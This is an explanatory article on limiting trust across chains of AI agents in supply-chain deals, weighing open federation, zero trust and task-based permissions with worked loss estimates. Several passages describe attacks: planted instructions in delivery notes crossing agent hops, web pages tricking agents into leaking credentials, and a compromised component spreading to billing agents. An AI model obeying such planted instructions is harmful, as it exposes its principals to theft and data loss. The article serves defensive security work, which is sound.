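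Companies in real trading networks have unequal numbers of partners, which lowers the threshold. Suppose half the companies have 2 partners and half have 18. The average is still ten, but a compromise that follows a random link is nine times as likely to reach a company with 18 partners as one with 2. The companies it reaches have an average of 15.4 further partners, so it can keep spreading once q exceeds about 6.5%. The buyer should therefore question a supplier with sixty customers more closely about containment than one with six.

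### When another hop pays for itself

Suppose a successful attack would cost the buyer 2 million euros. A compromise at the carrier has to cross two hops, first to the supplier and then to the buyer. With q = 0.2, the buyer's expected loss from the carrier is 0.01 × 0.2² × 2,000,000 = 800 euros a year. If using this carrier saves the buyer 20 euros per delivery, the buyer breaks even at 40 deliveries a year.

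The same calculation works for a whole ring of contacts. The next table uses invented gains of 10,000 euros a year from each partner, 1,000 from each contact two hops away and 50 from each contact three hops away. The gains shrink with distance because the buyer would use distant contacts less often.

| Distance | Companies | Yearly gain (invented) | Expected yearly loss at q = 0.05 | Expected yearly loss at q = 0.2 |
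|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 10 | 100,000 euros | 10,000 euros | 40,000 euros |
| Two hops | 90 | 90,000 euros | 4,500 euros | 72,000 euros |
| Three hops | 810 | 40,500 euros | 2,025 euros | 129,600 euros |

At q = 0.2, the buyer should stop at two hops, because the expected loss from a third would be about three times the gain. At q = 0.05, the gain from the third hop exceeds the expected loss, so a buyer that improves containment can allow a longer chain. Cutting q from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the expected loss from a contact two hops away by a factor of 16, and from one three hops away by a factor of 64.

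The 800 euros is the average yearly loss per contact, based on a 1-in-2,500 chance each year of losing 2 million. That average can mislead a company that couldn't survive losing 2 million. With 90 such contacts, the chance of at least one loss is about 3.5% a year, which a large manufacturer might accept and a small one might not.

The calculation also changes if the buyer gives the carrier's agent its own login, because a compromise at the carrier no longer has to get through the supplier. If one hop remains, the expected loss rises to 4,000 euros a year. If the login alone is enough to do the damage, the expected loss rises to 20,000 euros a year. A hop count made before the buyer approved the agent may therefore be too high.

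The buyer can estimate q by testing. Reid and colleagues recommend that organizations attack the combined system in joint exercises, because tests on single agents don't reliably show what will spread. With its partners' consent, the buyer could plant harmless instructions in test delivery notes and count how many cross a hop. If 59 in a row fail to cross, the buyer can be about 95% confident that q is below 5% for that kind of attack, though a cleverer attack might succeed more often.

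### Shared partners, models and suppliers

In a regional freight market, many companies would use the same carriers. Suppose the buyer's ten partners choose their contacts from the same 30 companies, so that each of the 30 works with three of the partners. The buyer then has 40 companies within two hops instead of 100, and the chance that attackers compromise at least one falls from 63% to 33%.

A compromise at any of the 30 now has three routes to the buyer. At q = 0.2, the chance that it gets through by at least one is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, compared with 4% for a single route. The buyer can expect 0.035 compromises a year to reach it from two hops away, almost the same as the 0.036 without overlap. But each contact is riskier, so it has to be worth about 2,300 euros a year to break even, instead of 800.

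Reid and colleagues also expect companies on both sides of a deal to use the same few commercial models. Multiplying q by itself assumes that the buyer's agent might resist an attack that fooled the supplier's agent. If both run on the same model, the attack may well work on both or on neither. Suppose one attack in five always works on that model and the other four never do. The chance of crossing both hops is then 0.2 instead of 0.04, and the expected loss from the carrier is 4,000 euros a year instead of 800. In this extreme case, hops after the first add no protection, so a compromised warehouse is as dangerous as a compromised supplier.

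A shared service can make the hop count misleading. If the buyer and the warehouse use the same login service, an attacker who breaks into it can reach the buyer without going through the carrier or the supplier. Suppose all 100 companies within two hops depend on that service, and attackers have a 1% chance of compromising it each year. An average of one company a year would be affected, the same as if each company had its own independent 1% risk. But with the shared service, all 100 would be affected at once, so the buyer couldn't switch to a safe carrier among them.

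### The case for open federation

Marro and Torr make the strongest argument for letting agents connect freely. Companies with many users have an incentive to keep their systems closed, because customers who can't take their data or contacts elsewhere tend to stay. Agents weaken that strategy because they can use websites built for people. Marro and Torr report that agents' success rate on WebArena, a test of website tasks, rose in three years from 8.87% to 71.6%, close to the human score of 78.24%. They conclude that open connections are coming regardless and that researchers should build the safeguards now. They acknowledge that malicious web pages can trick agents into revealing credentials, and that people who only monitor a system are worse at stepping in when it fails.

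Strict hop limits can favor large platforms, a drawback missing from the tables. If every company refused to deal beyond one hop, a new carrier that wanted forty customers would need forty approvals, while a large freight platform that already had those approvals would be one hop from everyone. Companies would send their loads through the platform, and the carriers behind it would again be two hops away, but under the platform's rules. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) warns that without decentralized alternatives, agents may end up divided among the existing large platforms. It names agent marketplaces and tools from Amazon, OpenAI and Google as early examples. Rothschild and colleagues point out that such platforms can filter out fraudulent agents and insure customers against mistakes, but that a few dominant ones could also use their position to extract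 large profits.

But Marro and Torr defend the ability to connect, and a company can let an agent connect without accepting all its requests. If all 40 members of a federation accepted each other's requests without further checks, each would have 39 others one hop away. Attackers would have a 32% chance of compromising at least one of those 39 in a year, compared with 9.6% for ten chosen partners. The federation's central authority could also fail, as DigiNotar did, and a platform creates the same single point of failure.

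### Checking every request

Zero trust is the opposite approach. John Kindervag coined the term at the research company Forrester. Rose, Borchert and colleagues set out its principles in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), NIST Special Publication 800-207. They compare older company networks to an airport, where anyone who gets past the security checkpoint, including an attacker, can walk around the boarding area. Zero trust instead puts a checkpoint in front of each resource and assumes that an attacker is already inside.

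One component, the policy engine, decides whether to allow each request. A second opens or closes the connection, and a third enforces the decision at the resource. If the carrier's agent asks for an unloading slot, the buyer's policy engine could check the agent's key and recent behavior, the supplier's confirmation and the time. Approval would cover only that slot, so a later request for the gate code would need a new decision.

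Here, the number of hops hardly matters. The buyer can give a warehouse three hops away what it needs if the evidence is good, and can refuse even the supplier if it isn't. Li and Xia's records of particular claims would suit this approach, because the buyer would check the evidence for each action against its own policy and the authorities it accepts.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government cyber agencies, gives a hypothetical example of what can happen without repeated checks. A company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer service agent and grants broad access at startup. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on its stored approvals, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

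Checking every request is a lot of work. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (November 2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that 17 of 22 federal agencies had not fully addressed selected guidance in their zero trust plans. Officials cited limited staff and funding among the reasons. The finding is about planning, and the agencies were still introducing zero trust, but a valve manufacturer probably has fewer security staff than a federal agency. Rose and colleagues also expect an initial adjustment period in which badly configured rules reject legitimate requests.

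The evidence may also be unavailable. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a bare trust score from another company is worse than no score if the receiver naively trusts it, because the companies' agents work under different norms. Sending the evidence behind the score would mean disclosing internal conversation logs. The paper concludes that a system should refuse to act on a trust signal it can't assess for itself. That is sound advice for a gate code, but a buyer that applied it to every message would often fail to collect its valves from the warehouse.

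Practice is well behind the theory. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues for a separate authorization decision each time an agent uses a tool. It found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists how to apply zero trust to agents as an open question.

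Zero trust still has a central point of failure. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator's mistake in the policy engine's rules, or an outage, could stop a whole company from working. Zero trust also doesn't replace federation. For projects between two organizations, they note that special accounts for the partner's staff quickly become hard to manage and that a shared identity system is faster to set up. According to TechInformed, the six agencies' guidance says operators should deny access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. If every company kept its own registry, a new carrier would have to get onto each one, which again favors the large platforms.

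### Letting the task set the limit

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a middle course, in which the limit depends on the task and its stakes. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent could have standing permission based on its organization, a current safety certificate or a good reputation. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ended, with a person's approval where appropriate.

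The paper also suggests how the buyer could oversee a carrier it can't observe directly. The supplier's agent monitors the carrier's agent, signs a report on its work and sends it to the buyer. The buyer then checks how well the supplier monitors the carrier. The buyer needs a reason to trust the supplier's checks, so the paper suggests having a third party certify them. An agent that can do a job but can't judge other agents should consult an outside verifier before it delegates.

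Conditions can also respond to events. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority a delegation grants from the part of it the agent may currently use. If the supplier reports a break-in on Wednesday, the buyer could suspend the carrier's authority over the valve order without revoking its credentials, and restore it once the supplier has dealt with the problem.

The proposal's weakest part is its use of reputation scores, since the objection in *Protecting the System* applies to any score that comes from another company. A buyer can avoid much of this problem by basing standing permissions on its own delivery records. Somebody also has to sort tasks by their stakes, and permissions that are each harmless can be risky in combination. An agent allowed to see the dock's opening hours, the booked slots and the trucks' registration numbers may know enough to plan a theft.

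### Three requests

The three requests below show how the limits differ in practice. Except for the 1% yearly chance of compromise used earlier, the figures are invented. They are for the worst case, in which a compromised contact can do all the damage directly.

| Request | Most that one compromised contact could cost | Expected loss per contact per year |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public timetable | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
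| Book freight | 65,000 euros: a 5,000-euro budget and a 60,000-euro load | 650 euros |
| Open customer records | 2,000,000 euros | 20,000 euros |

The buyer publishes its dock's opening hours, and an unknown agent asks to read them. All three positions allow this. Rose and colleagues say that zero trust principles do not directly apply to a public page that requires no login. The buyer can let any agent read the page, however many hops away, without knowing who is asking. It should still limit how many requests it answers from one source.

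The limit would be too loose if the page disclosed more than the buyer intended. For example, if it also showed free slots, a competitor's agent could check it every minute and work out how many deliveries the buyer was getting. The buyer might notice a steady stream of requests from agents that never book, and should then move the free slots behind a login. If legitimate drivers keep phoning to ask for the opening hours, the request limit is probably too tight.

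The three positions differ on booking freight. Open federation would let the supplier's agent hire any member with a truck. Zero trust would require a check on every booking, however often the buyer had used the carrier before. Conditional extension would let the supplier's agent choose from an agreed list of carriers and spend up to a set amount without asking.

The third option suits this task best. Authority to book can extend two hops from the buyer, to a listed carrier, but no further. The buyer could enforce this with Ibrahim and Li's depth limit and an expiry time. The warehouse may report weights and times, but the buyer must approve its $600 handling charge. If no listed carrier has a truck, the supplier's agent can collect quotes from other federation members and let a person choose.

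The spending limit doesn't protect the valves. A thief who controlled the carrier's agent could send a truck, load 60,000 euros' worth of valves and disappear, having spent very little of the freight budget. Before loading, the supplier should confirm the truck with the carrier, using a phone number it already has.

If people approve nearly every unlisted carrier that the supplier's agent proposes, and the loads arrive safely, the limit may be too tight. The buyer should still extend it slowly, and could start by accepting new carriers for cheap loads. Fifty loads without a theft rule out only theft rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the expected loss on a 60,000-euro load would be 3,600 euros. A truck that matches no booking, or a charge from a company that nobody named, would be a sign that the limit is too loose.

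**Opening customer records.** The buyer sometimes ships valves directly to its customers, and the carrier's agent asks for access to the customer database to find an address. No outside agent should have that access, not even the supplier's. The buyer's software can look up the one address and send it to the carrier for that delivery. If a partner needs more, a person at the buyer should approve each record, and the access should end with the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies go further and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would keep even the buyer's own agent out of the database.

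The buyer can check whether the limit is too loose by comparing the number of addresses it releases with the number of deliveries. A carrier with 25 deliveries a day should need about 25 addresses. Rose and colleagues describe a similar check, in which an alert goes off if a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly opens more than 100.

If the limit is too tight, people may bypass the database, so its log may not show the problem. A dispatcher tired of waiting for single addresses may email the carrier a spreadsheet of all of them. That spreadsheet could list thousands of customers, and the buyer would have no record of who opened it. If this happens, the buyer should make the lookup faster before adding more restrictions.
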